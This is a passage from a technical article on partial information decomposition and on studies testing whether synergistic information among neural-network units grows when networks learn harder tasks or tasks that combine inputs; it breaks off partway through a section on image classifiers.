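# Growth of synergistic information in neural networks that learn harder and multimodal tasks

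## Synergy, redundancy and how they are measured in a neural network

Synergistic information is information that a group of variables carries jointly but no smaller part of the group carries. The idea belongs to information theory, the mathematical study of how much one quantity reveals about another. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two letters, one containing an encrypted message and the other containing instructions for decrypting it. Either letter alone reveals nothing about the message, but together they reveal all of it. If both letters instead contained the same unencrypted message, the information would be redundant, and the recipient could still read the message if one letter were lost.

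Information can be arranged in the same ways in an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that each compute a number from the numbers in the layer before. The information a trained network extracts from an image or a sentence may be in one unit, in several units that duplicate one another, or only in the joint pattern of several. Some experiments on small networks found that the share held jointly grows when tasks become harder or use more than one kind of input. Other experiments suggest the opposite, and the mathematics of measuring this share is unsettled, so the terms need careful definition.

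### Mutual information

The entropy of a variable Y, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures its uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable that equals 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise is easier to guess, so its entropy is lower, at 0.811 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and unlike a correlation coefficient it picks up relationships of any shape. X may also be a pair or a larger group, in which case I(X₁, X₂; Y) is what the pair reveals about Y when someone looks at both members. X₁ and X₂ are then the sources and Y is the target.

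The joint information does not distinguish redundancy from synergy. Two units that are exact copies of a random bit together carry 1 bit of information about it. Two units that differ when the bit is 1 and match when it is 0 also carry 1 bit together, but neither unit alone carries any information about it.

### Three equations and four unknowns

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to tell such cases apart, which now goes by the name of partial information decomposition, or PID. It splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: redundancy R, which each source carries on its own; unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one of them carries; and synergy S, which is available only from both together. The parts have to add up to the mutual informations that Shannon's theory already supplies:

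I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

These three equations have four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives S − R = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y), but classical information theory cannot determine S and R separately. A difference of zero could mean that both are zero or that both are large and equal. Calculating each part requires a definition for one of the four, and most researchers define redundancy.

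Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to measuring redundancy since 2010 and find no consensus on the best. This is partly because several properties that people wanted from a redundancy rule contradict one another, so no rule can have all of them. Two of the simpler rules matter most for neural networks.

Minimum mutual information, or MMI, sets redundancy equal to whatever the less informative source carries:

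R = min{ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) }

Putting this into the three equations leaves the weaker source with no unique information at all, and the synergy comes out as

S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − max{ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) }

which is the extra information that the weaker source adds once the stronger one is known. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, gave the rule its justification. Suppose that all the variables are jointly Gaussian, that the target is a single number, and that redundancy and unique information depend only on how each source separately relates to the target. Then MMI is the only decomposition possible, and three earlier proposals that look quite different on paper all reduce to it. The proof does not carry over to a target with several dimensions. Outside the Gaussian case, Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded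 in information decomposition*, treat MMI as an upper bound on redundancy. With two sources S − R is fixed, so an upper bound on redundancy is an upper bound on synergy too.

The other rule, I_min, is the one Williams and Beer put forward with the framework itself. It works through the target's possible values one at a time. For each value y, it takes the information that each source gives about that particular value, keeps the smallest, and averages the results:

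R = Σ p(y) · min over sources of I(Y = y; Xᵢ)

Here I(Y = y; Xᵢ) is the specific information, the average drop in surprise at the outcome y for someone who has seen Xᵢ.

I_min and MMI give different results when the sources are informative about different outcomes. In one of Williams and Beer's examples, the target has three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2. The first source reveals whether the value is 2, and the second reveals whether it is 1. Each source alone carries 0.918 bits about the target, and together they determine it fully (1.585 bits). I_min gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, a third of a bit of unique information for each source, and a third of a bit of synergy. MMI counts all 0.918 bits as redundant, which doubles the synergy to two thirds of a bit. MMI never yields less redundancy or less synergy than I_min, because an average of minimums can never exceed the minimum of the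 averages. Both rules compare how much each source reveals but ignore what it reveals, and this weakness matters when judging whether measured growth in synergy is real.

### Four small cases

The table applies MMI to four systems in which each source is a fair coin toss. The two sources are independent in the first, second and fourth rows. XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when the inputs differ, and AND outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. All figures are in bits.

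| Target Y | Total information | Redundancy | Unique to X₁ | Unique to X₂ | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| COPY of X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The bit that X₁ and X₂ both duplicate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of X₁ and X₂ | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first three rows are pure types, and any sensible rule should reproduce them. (The name COPY varies between authors: in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) it stands for a target that reproduces both inputs, which is a much more contentious case.)

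AND has both redundancy and synergy. Its output is 1 a quarter of the time, so the output's entropy is 0.811 bits. If the first input is 0, the output must be 0, and if the first input is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing the first input therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, which means that input supplies 0.311 bits. The second input supplies the same amount. Under MMI, those 0.311 bits are redundant and the remaining half bit is synergy. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports the same figures for I_min, which agrees with MMI here because the two inputs are equally informative about each outcome.

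*Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) disputes that answer, arguing that the two inputs cannot share any information because they are independent. Redundancy is then zero, each input has 0.311 bits of unique information, and synergy is only 0.189 bits. The synergistic share of an AND gate is therefore 62% under the earlier method and 23% under this one.

Synergy can also arise without a logic gate. For example, a unit that adds up two uncorrelated Gaussian sources with some noise can have a correlation of 0.5 with each source. By Barrett's formulas, each source then carries about 0.21 bits about the unit's output and the pair carries 0.5, so MMI gives 0.29 bits of synergy even though the unit only sums its inputs. The pair carries more information than the two sources' separate amounts added together, which Barrett attributes to the logarithm in Shannon's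 definition. If information were measured as the reduction in variance, the two contributions would add up exactly.

### More than two units

With three sources, new kinds of term appear, such as the information available both from unit 1 alone and from units 2 and 3 together. There is one term for every collection of groups of sources in which no group contains another. Two sources give 4 terms, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579, and six give 7,828,352. For eight sources, Williams and Beer put the number above 5 × 10²². These counts follow the Dedekind numbers, which mathematicians had computed only as far as the ninth when *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) appeared, so the number of terms was unknown even for a tiny layer of ten units.

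Better algorithms help only a little. In *The Fast Möbius Transform*, Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024) found a direct formula for the coefficients that turn redundancies into separate terms, whereas earlier work had to solve the whole system of equations. They used it to decompose the information in five frequency bands of the brain's electrical activity. Riedl and Rosas regard the full decomposition as intractable for six or more sources, so studies of networks measure something smaller than the full decomposition.

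The usual substitute is pairwise synergy: compute S for two units at a time and average over pairs. A layer of ten units has 45 pairs and a model with a thousand components has 499,500, which is a lot of arithmetic but feasible, and a random sample of pairs will do if it is not. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, report pairwise figures in their main text. They also compute what they call a full-order value, for which MMI provides a shortcut. With all M units of a layer as sources, synergy is

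S = I(all units; Y) − the largest I(A; Y) for any group A of M − 1 units

or in other words the least information one could lose by removing a single unit.

Pairwise and full-order synergy can differ, so one can't substitute for the other. If the target is the parity of three random bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, no two bits give any information about it. Pairwise synergy is therefore zero, while full-order synergy is one bit. If the target is instead the XOR of the first two bits, removing the third loses no information, so full-order synergy is zero. The pairwise average is a third of a bit because only one of the three pairs determines the target. Proca and colleagues found that the two measures responded similarly to task and training method in their own networks, but this doesn't guarantee that they will in others.

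A different shortcut gives up on separating synergy from redundancy and reports only which of them prevails. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, call it the O-information. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2) · H(all variables) + Σⱼ [ H(Xⱼ) − H(all variables except Xⱼ) ]

A negative value means that synergy dominates and a positive value that redundancy does. There is no target; every variable has the same standing.

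Two independent random bits and their XOR have a joint entropy of 2 bits, since any two of the three variables determine the third. Each variable alone has an entropy of 1 bit and each pair has 2 bits, so the formula gives 1 × 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. For three copies of one random bit, the joint entropy, the entropy of each variable and the entropy of each pair are all 1 bit, so the formula gives 1 × 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1.

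The O-information takes little computation because the number of entropies it requires grows only linearly with the number of variables. But it lets synergy and redundancy cancel out. If the two triples are treated as a single system of six variables, the joint entropy is 3 bits, and removing any one variable leaves it at 3, so Ω = 4 × 3 + 6 × (1 − 3) = 0. The combined system has a full bit each of synergy and redundancy, yet it gets the same score as six unrelated coin tosses. A fall in O-information during training can therefore come from more synergy or from less redundancy.

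### What a study of a network has to choose

Researchers must first choose which units to measure. In small networks the units are neurons, and Proca and colleagues sometimes also treat the network's inputs as sources. Language models have too many neurons to analyze in pairs, so researchers use larger units. Riedl and Rosas describe a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that uses attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and experts, the interchangeable sub-networks that some models switch between. The researchers reduce each head or expert to one number per token (a word or piece of a word), the length of its output vector. The decomposition therefore omits whatever the vector's direction contributes to the computation.

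The target matters just as much, because synergy is always about a particular target. Two units that hold the two inputs of an XOR gate carry one bit of synergy about the gate's output but none about the first input, because one of the units already contains that input. Proca and colleagues use the joint state of the next layer as the target, so their figures measure the information passed on, whether or not it is useful. In a network that classifies images, the target can instead be the correct label. Language-model studies often use the activities of two heads at one token as the sources and the activity of the same two heads a little later as the target. This needs an extension of PID called integrated information decomposition, which, as Jansma and colleagues explain, splits the information on the source side and the target side at once. With two units on each side, it has sixteen terms,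 while ordinary PID has four. A finding about one of these targets may not hold for another.

The formulas assume known probabilities, but an experimenter has to estimate them from a finite sample of continuous activations. One solution is to sort each unit's activity into a few bins and count how often each combination occurs. For networks trained on logic gates, Proca and colleagues used three bins between 0 and 5, and checked their results with other schemes of 3, 4, 5 and 10 bins. Counting quickly becomes difficult as units are added, because ten units with three bins each have 59,049 possible joint states, most of which won't appear in a modest sample. For tasks with continuous inputs, they used a Gaussian copula, a method that reshapes each variable's distribution into a bell curve and then applies the Gaussian formulas. This needs far fewer samples, but it assumes a Gaussian form of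 dependence between the variables, which cannot represent an XOR relationship.

Finally, synergy can be reported as an amount or as a share of the total information. Proca and colleagues divide synergy by total mutual information, so this normalized synergy can rise only if the share of redundant or unique information falls. The amount and the share can move in opposite directions. If a network's units carry 0.1 bits about the target before training, 0.06 of them synergistic, and 2 bits after training, 1 of them synergistic, then the amount of synergy has grown almost seventeenfold while its share has dropped from 60% to 50%. The language-model study that Riedl and Rosas describe instead ranks units by how synergistic or redundant they are relative to the rest. A ranking can show where synergy is within a model, but on its own it cannot show whether the total has changed.

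### Synergy among units and synergy between modalities

So far the sources have mostly been parts of a network. The same equations work when the sources are kinds of input, or modalities, such as a picture and its caption, and the target is the right answer to a question about them. The two uses share a vocabulary and are easy to confuse. When the target is the right answer, synergy between modalities is a property of the task, while synergy among units describes how a particular network holds its information. The first kind is high when neither the picture nor the caption is enough alone, and one can compute it from a dataset without training anything.

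Synergy between a task's modalities does not necessarily produce synergy among a network's units. Suppose that the picture supplies one random bit, the caption supplies another, and the answer is their XOR. The synergy between the modalities about the answer is 1 bit, the maximum. A network can solve this task with a last hidden layer in which one unit equals the XOR. That unit carries the whole answer by itself, so the synergy among the layer's units about the answer is zero, even though the network has integrated the two modalities.

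A network can also have synergy among its units when the task has none between its modalities. Suppose the answer is a copy of the picture's bit, so the task requires no integration. If one hidden unit holds the caption's bit and another holds the XOR of both bits, neither unit alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it. The units therefore have a full bit of synergy. Training may never produce such a network, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks tend to resemble the first construction, this one, or neither.

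### The question and three answers to it

Proca and colleagues hold that synergy among a network's units grows as the network learns to solve harder and more varied tasks, because combining several inputs or serving several modalities favors information that units carry jointly. A contrary view is that learning makes information about the answer easier to read from single units, so that representational complexity, the average number of units one must observe together to obtain a piece of information, goes down. A third view is that part of the measured growth comes from the redundancy rule, the estimator and the normalization, and would shrink or disappear under other reasonable choices.

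## The view that synergy grows when tasks require combining inputs

Proca and colleagues took their hypothesis from brain research. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) mapped where the human brain carries information redundantly and where it does so synergistically, and found that synergy was concentrated in regions that support complex thought. They did not establish how a system comes to be organized this way. Researchers can study that question in small artificial networks because, unlike brains, these can be retrained from scratch.

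### The pattern in the brain

Redundancy protects a system against damage and noise. But Luppi and colleagues point out that a system can't compute anything useful from copies of the same information alone, and at some point it has to combine different pieces.

They used functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, from 100 people at rest. They divided each brain into 232 regions and analyzed every pair, treating the two regions' activity at one moment as the sources and their activity slightly later as the target. They applied integrated information decomposition with the MMI rule and kept two of its sixteen terms, the information that is redundant at both moments and the information that is synergistic at both. They then ranked the regions by total synergy with all the others, ranked them again by total redundancy, and subtracted each region's redundancy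 rank from its synergy rank.

Regions that handle movement, touch and vision were relatively redundant. Association cortex, which receives input from many other brain regions, was relatively synergistic, especially in the networks that neuroscientists associate with executive control and with thought detached from the immediate surroundings. To check what the regions do, the researchers compared their map with NeuroSynth, a database that links brain locations to topics in thousands of published scanning studies. The redundant end matched hearing, vision and motion, while the synergistic end matched social cognition, memory and cognitive control. These scores are relative, so a region at the synergistic end may still have more redundancy than synergy in absolute terms.

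The anatomy fits the idea that synergy comes from combining inputs. Redundancy was stronger between regions with a direct physical connection, while synergy was stronger between regions without one. Synergy was also higher when two regions had very different patterns of connections to the rest of the cortex, and so had different information to contribute. In a comparison with ten awake macaques, synergy made up a larger share of the total information flow in humans, while the share of redundancy was the same in both species.

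All of these findings compare regions or species in subjects who weren't doing a task, so they don't show that learning raises synergy. Recordings made during tasks also make the differences between regions less clear. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* reports on five marmosets that heard sequences of sounds with occasional odd ones. The brain's signals about the unexpected sounds were synergistic even within auditory cortex, a sensory area. Whether a region looks synergistic evidently depends on which information is measured.

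Learning can also raise redundancy. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) found that redundancy among neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques increased as the animals learned to judge the orientation of visual patterns. The proposed explanation is that feedback from the rest of the brain spreads the animal's current belief about the stimulus to all the sensory neurons, so their responses have more in common. Redundancy was measured with Fisher information, which captures how precisely neurons distinguish nearby stimuli, so it isn't quite the same as redundancy in PID. The result is compatible with what Proca and colleagues expect of sensory areas, where they think robustness matters most. But it rules out the general claim that learning makes neural populations more synergistic, though learning to combine inputs may still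 do so.

### Why combining inputs might favor joint codes

Proca and colleagues ask how one network could perform two tasks. It could give each task its own group of neurons. Information about a task would then be unique to certain neurons, or redundant if several neurons duplicate it. Alternatively, the network could use the same neurons for both tasks and distinguish the tasks by how those neurons behave together.

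Sharing units between tasks can create synergy. Suppose one unit is active when the correct answer is "left" in task A and when the correct answer is "right" in task B, and a second unit indicates which task is under way. If both tasks and both answers are equally common, neither unit alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it. Because the network uses the first unit for both tasks, later layers can't interpret it without the second. If the network had a separate unit for each task, each could be interpreted alone.

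The researchers expect networks to move toward shared codes when they have to handle varied tasks, partly because these codes can hold more information in a given number of units. This isn't guaranteed, because a network can combine two inputs and then store the result in a single unit, leaving no synergy about the answer in that layer, as the XOR example in the previous section showed. In preliminary work with logic gates, networks relied more on their synergistic neurons when the gate required combining inputs. The researchers then tested the idea in two learning experiments.

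Both experiments measure normalized pairwise synergy toward the next layer (or, in a network with feedback, toward the same layer's next state). A rise means that a larger share of the information that pairs of sources pass on is synergistic. The total amount of synergy, or the synergy about the right answer, may not have increased.

### An agent that learns XOR from barriers

The first experiment uses Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world for testing physical common sense in artificial agents. The agent stands on a platform between two pits, one in front and one behind. One pit contains a reward of 4 points and the other a penalty of 1 point. The agent can't see into either pit, and entering one ends the episode. The only useful actions are to go forward or backward.

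The barriers on the agent's left and right together show where the reward is. Each barrier is either a wall (0) or a cardboard box (1). The reward is in front of the agent if the barriers are the same and behind it if they differ. This is XOR, so an agent that looks at only one barrier can do no better than guess.

The agent's inputs are its health, velocity and position, plus three "raycasts", lines projected forward, left and right that detect the type and distance of the object they hit. It has to learn what the barriers mean by trial and error, using proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method that gradually makes rewarded actions more likely. The network that chooses its actions has two layers of ten neurons.

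In one training sequence, agents learned this two-barrier task and then a version with a third barrier directly in front of them. In this version, the reward is behind the agent when an odd number of the three barriers are boxes. Knowing only two of the barriers no longer helps, so the agent has to take account of all three. Agents moved to the next task once they reached the maximum reward, or after 2 million steps if they never did.

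The researchers measured synergy at the end of each stage, with the weights frozen. Both times, they tested each agent on every arrangement of barriers in its training sequence, so a change between the two measurements can't come from a change in the test. They sorted the activity into bins and calculated synergy first for pairs of raycasts, with the first layer as the target, and then for pairs of neurons deeper in the network.

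Agents had significantly more synergy after training on the three-barrier task than before (P < 0.01), even though they never learned the task perfectly. Agents trained only on three barriers also had more synergy than agents trained only on two, so the rise doesn't depend on having learned another task first.

Pairwise synergy can rise here because the target is the next layer. For example, a network might check in one layer whether the left and right barriers match, and bring in the front barrier in the next. The left and right barriers would then provide synergistic information about the neuron that stores the result of the check. The rise can't be pairwise synergy about the correct move, since no two of the three barriers reveal anything about it.

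A second training sequence kept two barriers and lengthened the platform to 10, 20 and then 30 units. The agent had to keep going in the right direction for longer before it received any reward, and it is harder to learn from a reward that comes long after the decision that earned it. The agents mastered all the lengths, and their synergy didn't change significantly. Proca and colleagues conclude that a new task raises synergy when it brings a new source of information to integrate. On a longer platform, the agent can apply the rule it already knows and repeat the same action more often.

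The comparison shows that extra training and a delayed reward aren't enough to produce the rise in synergy. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of integration, because adding the third barrier gave the agent another relevant input and also required it to learn a more complicated rule. A useful control would be a third barrier that the agent could act on directly, such as one that settles the direction by itself whenever it is present. Neither training sequence included such a task. If synergy rose there too, then using more inputs would be enough to raise it, without combining them.

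It is also unclear where in the network the rise occurs. In these agents, synergy was highest between the raycasts and the first layer. An agent that starts to use its forward raycast gains two more pairs of inputs to combine, forward with left and forward with right, and this alone may raise the average synergy over pairs of raycasts. That would still be integration in the ordinary sense, but it would be weaker evidence of how the hidden neurons share information. The researchers call their comparison of layers preliminary and note that they didn't control for the different numbers of sources at each layer.

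### Pairs of decision tasks

The other experiment uses NeuroGym, a collection of tasks adapted from neuroscience experiments. Each "modality" is a block of numbers in the network's input, not images or sounds, and the two modalities differ only in their position in the input.

In each trial the network waits, receives two stimuli for a while, and then has to report which of them was stronger. The stimuli are numbers that the network must accumulate over time. Four tasks differ in which blocks contain stimuli and which block counts:

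| Task | Blocks that contain stimuli | Block to judge |
|---|---|---|
| DM1 | First | First |
| DM2 | Second | Second |
| CtxDM1 | Both | First |
| CtxDM2 | Both | Second |

An additional input specifies which task the network is doing. The network is recurrent, so its hidden layer, again with ten neurons, receives its own previous state along with each new input. This gives the layer a simple memory.

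Each network learned two of the four tasks. Proca and colleagues call a pair congruent if both tasks concern the same block, as with DM1 and CtxDM1 or DM2 and CtxDM2. The other four pairs are incongruent because their tasks concern different blocks. A network that learns a congruent pair can always use the same two numbers, while one that learns an incongruent pair needs to use all four.

The networks were also trained in two ways. In sequential training, a network spent 40,000 steps on one task and then 40,000 on the other. Networks trained this way often lose the earlier skill, known as catastrophic forgetting, because learning the new task overwrites weights that the old one relied on. The researchers did nothing to prevent this. In interleaved training, the two tasks alternated over the same total of 80,000 steps, so the network had to be able to do both. The comparison is therefore between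 networks that have been trained on two tasks and networks that can still perform both.

To measure synergy, the researchers ran each network for 100 trials. As sources, they used 45 randomly chosen pairs drawn from the inputs and hidden neurons at one time step. The target was the entire hidden layer at the next step.

For congruent pairs, accuracy and synergy were similar whether training was interleaved or sequential. What a network learned from the first task carried over to the second, so it had little to forget. For incongruent pairs, the networks formed two clusters. Those with interleaved training were more accurate and had more synergy than those with sequential training, which had partly forgotten the first task. Among networks with interleaved training, those trained on incongruent pairs had significantly more synergy than those trained on congruent pairs (P < 0.0001, n = 60).

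These two comparisons have different weaknesses and partly make up for each other. When the same incongruent pair is trained in two ways, the tasks are identical but the networks don't perform equally well, so the extra synergy might accompany any successful learning. Comparing incongruent with congruent pairs avoids this problem, because interleaved networks can do both of their tasks in either case, but it changes the inputs. In DM1 with CtxDM1, for example, the first block contains stimuli in every trial, while in DM1 with DM2 each block is empty half the time. Since the inputs are among the sources, some of the difference in measured synergy could come from the data rather than from what the network learned.

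Synergy was consistently higher for the individual incongruent pairs than for the congruent ones. Proca and colleagues say that incongruent tasks require a network to switch between attending to one modality and ignoring the other, but the pair DM1 and DM2 doesn't require switching. The unused block in these tasks contains no stimuli, so a network could in principle solve both with one fixed rule: add the first numbers of the blocks, add the second numbers, and compare the sums. All four incongruent pairs do require the network to draw on more of its inputs, so it is safer to link the higher synergy to that than to flexible switching.

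The methods section gives ten networks per setting, each from a different random starting point, but the figure captions give n = 20 for most comparisons. The captions probably count both sides of a comparison. Six task pairs with ten networks each would make 60, which matches the caption for the comparison of incongruent with congruent pairs. The Animal-AI result would then come from ten agents measured twice. That is enough to detect a large, consistent effect, but it is much weaker evidence that an effect is absent, as in the flat result on longer platforms, because ten agents could easily fail to reveal a small rise.

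### Reservoir computers evolved to predict

Evolutionary simulations offer another kind of test, since nobody trains the internal wiring toward a particular solution. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) used reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights, which combine the activity of the neurons into a prediction. The researchers wired 100 neurons in the pattern of the connections between 100 regions of the human cortex. They had the networks forecast six chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, including the Lorenz attractor, a simplified model of convection. After a short period of real data, each network had to continue for 1,000 steps using its own predictions as input.

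They didn't calculate PID synergy. Their measure, ψ, asks whether the forecast predicts its own next value better than the individual neurons do:

ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the forecast and the X's are the separate neurons. If ψ is positive, the forecast contains information about its own future that can't be accounted for by adding up what single neurons carry, so some of it must be synergistic. A negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information once for every neuron that has it. If ten identical neurons each carry one bit about the next forecast, and the forecast also carries one bit, then ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. Synergy elsewhere in the network could be hidden behind a number like that.

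The researchers evolved ten populations of 100 networks for 3,000 generations, varying settings such as the properties of the internal wiring and keeping the networks with the smallest prediction errors. As errors fell, ψ rose in every population. When they instead selected for high ψ and ignored accuracy, prediction errors also fell. The relationship held without selection too. Among 4,000 networks with random settings, forecasts with positive ψ usually succeeded, with a median probability of success above 0.8 across the six environments. In four of those environments, forecasts without positive ψ mostly failed.

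Tolle and colleagues also linked synergy more directly to learning. When they increased the training data for the best Lorenz system network from 10 time steps to 2,000, its predictions improved and positive ψ became more frequent. When they shuffled the trained output weights among the neurons, ψ dropped sharply along with accuracy. Shuffling did not change the neurons' capacity for joint activity, so the synergy in the forecast came from how the trained weights combined the neurons' outputs.

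This is good evidence that synergy and successful prediction go together in these networks, but weaker evidence about why. A rise in ψ can come from less redundancy, and the researchers found that part of the rise during evolution came from single neurons carrying less predictive information. They also acknowledge that selection may have acted on some hidden property that improves both prediction and ψ. Very high ψ sometimes brought temporary jumps in error, which they take as a sign that good performance needs a balance between synergy and redundancy.

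They also compared the six environments by how irregular and how chaotic each was, and found no consistent relationship between an environment's difficulty and how closely positive ψ was linked to success. If harder environments made networks depend more on synergy, that link should have been tighter in them.

### Separating integration from difficulty

An older evolutionary study separates task difficulty from the need for integration more clearly. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) evolved "animats", simulated agents with two sensors, four hidden elements and two motors, each of which is either on or off. An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a small world while blocks fall diagonally, and it has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its sensors detect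 only whether part of a block is directly overhead, and there is a gap between them, so a single reading provides little information about the block.

The researchers designed four tasks that require different amounts of memory:

| Task | Catch | Avoid | What the animat has to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | Size is visible at a glance; direction takes two readings |
| 2 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Both size and direction take several readings |
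| 3 | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | A glance narrows down the size; memory settles it |
| 4 | Sizes 3 and 6 | Sizes 4 and 5 | Readings from at least three time steps |

They ran evolution 50 times for each task, over 60,000 generations, and measured integrated information, written Φ. Φ is roughly how much a network's pattern of causes and effects changes when one cuts the network at its weakest point. It comes from a theory of consciousness, but here it can simply measure how hard a network is to divide into independent parts.

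Tasks 1 and 2 were equally hard, and animats ended up handling about 94% of the blocks correctly in both. But Φ was higher in Task 2 (P = 0.019), where animats can't distinguish the blocks at a single glance. Φ was zero in 7 of the 13 animats that solved Task 1 perfectly, but in only 6 of the 22 that solved Task 2 perfectly. When Albantakis and colleagues compared animats that performed about equally well, Φ was highest in Task 4, which required the most memory. All eight animats that got more than 90% of Task 4 right had integrated networks.

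They also repeated Task 1 with one sensor disabled. The task was formally the same, but a single sensor can't detect a block's size in one reading, so the animats had to infer it from a series of readings. Φ rose to a level similar to that in Task 4. In Animal-AI, by contrast, synergy rose after the researchers added an input. In both cases, the information needed for a decision was spread over more pieces, whether from different sensors or different moments.

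Φ and PID synergy aren't interchangeable, however. Φ is zero for any network without feedback loops, no matter how much it combines its inputs, and that includes every agent in the Animal-AI experiment. An XOR gate, for example, has a full bit of synergy but a Φ of zero. The animat results therefore support a related claim, that needing to integrate information over time favors networks whose parts depend on one another, but they don't directly confirm that the synergistic share of information rises.

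Riedl and Rosas have since put the distinction between integration and difficulty in general terms. They conjecture that a task is hard for a model because of its "synergistic depth", the degree to which the right answer depends on considering several factors jointly, and that this can differ greatly from how hard people find the task. Their example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, which became known because language models got it wrong. The short distance suggests walking, but the purpose of the trip requires bringing the car. People find the question easy, even though answering it correctly requires considering the distance and the purpose together.

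Synergistic depth would make the claim easier to test, because researchers could calculate it for a task before training a network and then check whether synergy in the trained network follows it. The existing experiments loosely fit such a relationship, since depth differs between two-bit and three-bit XOR but not between platforms of different lengths. But Riedl and Rosas also stress that the theory doesn't dictate the choice of parts, target, time scale or redundancy rule, and these studies differ on nearly all of those choices.

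Synergy may also grow because a network has too few units. Albantakis and colleagues note that a network with a Φ of zero could solve any of their tasks if it had enough elements and time steps. Integrated networks had the advantage because only four hidden elements were available. Proca and colleagues suggest that synergy may similarly rise in their networks because more task-relevant information has to fit into only ten neurons. If so, the rise should be smaller in a wider network that learned the same tasks, since it could use separate units for each purpose, whereas a rise caused by combining inputs should persist. Proca and colleagues repeated their logic-gate experiments with twenty neurons per layer, but their Animal-AI and NeuroGym networks all had ten.

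## The view that learning makes information easier to read from single units

An image classifier with spare capacity differs from a crowded layer of ten neurons. It has to produce an answer from pixels that each reveal little about the picture. Researchers who tracked information about that answer through training found that it becomes available from smaller groups of units, and much of it from single units.

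### Counting the units one has to observe

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, asked how many units one has to observe at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. Each term in a partial information decomposition corresponds to the groups of units that give access to some piece of information. The degree of synergy of a term, m, is the size of the smallest such group. If unit 3 alone provides the information, and units 1 and 2 together also provide it, then m is 1, because unit 3 is enough. Representational complexity is the average of m, with each term weighted by the information in it:

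C = Σ Π(α) · m(α) / I(all units; Y)

Here Π(α) is the information in the term α, and Y is the label. C equals 1 when single units provide all the information about Y. It equals the number of units in the layer when no information about Y is available without observing all of them.

For two units, the formula reduces to

C = 1 + S / I(X₁, X₂; Y)

which is one plus the normalized synergy that Proca and colleagues report. If C fell while normalized synergy rose for the same pair, the same target and the same redundancy rule, one of the two results would have to be wrong.

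Ehrlich and colleagues calculated C for some simple codes:

| Code | C |
|---|---|
| Four classes, one binary unit per class ("one-hot") | 1 |
| Four classes as two binary digits, each digit held by two units | 1.21 |
| Sixteen classes as four binary digits, one unit per digit | 1.67 |
| Sixteen classes, one binary unit per class | 1 |
| XOR of two units with eight levels each | 1.89 |
| Parity of three units with eight levels each | 2.83 |

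In a one-hot code, each class has its own unit, and the single active unit identifies the class, so C is 1. A binary code that packs sixteen classes into four units raises C to only 1.67, even though identifying a class requires all four units, because C is an average and smaller groups of units already provide part of the information. Even a single bit can be hard to access, as in the XOR code.

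These values depend on the "shared exclusions" redundancy rule, which bases redundancy on the possibilities that several observations all rule out. XOR has a C of 1.89 rather than 2 because of this rule. With ordinary two-level units, the same rule gives XOR a C of only about 1.42.

### What happens in image classifiers

Ordinary networks are hard to analyze this way because their activity is continuous and deterministic. Two different images almost never produce the same state, so each layer formally keeps all the information about the label, however the network is trained. Sorting the activity into bins after training gives less trivial numbers, but they mostly reflect how tightly similar images cluster. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore restricted each unit to eight possible values during both training and analysis, which limits how much information a layer can hold and makes the mutual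 information meaningful.

Their main network learned to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of small grayscale images. It has 784 input pixels, three successive layers of five units each, and ten output units, one per digit. The five-unit layers are small enough for a full decomposition. Over 20 training runs from different random starting weights, the networks reached 95.1% accuracy on new images. C fell during training in all three five-unit layers and was lower in each successive layer.

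A value near 1 means that nearly every piece of information about the digit can be read from at least one unit on its own. No single unit can hold the whole answer, because identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.32 bits and a unit with eight levels can hold at most 3.

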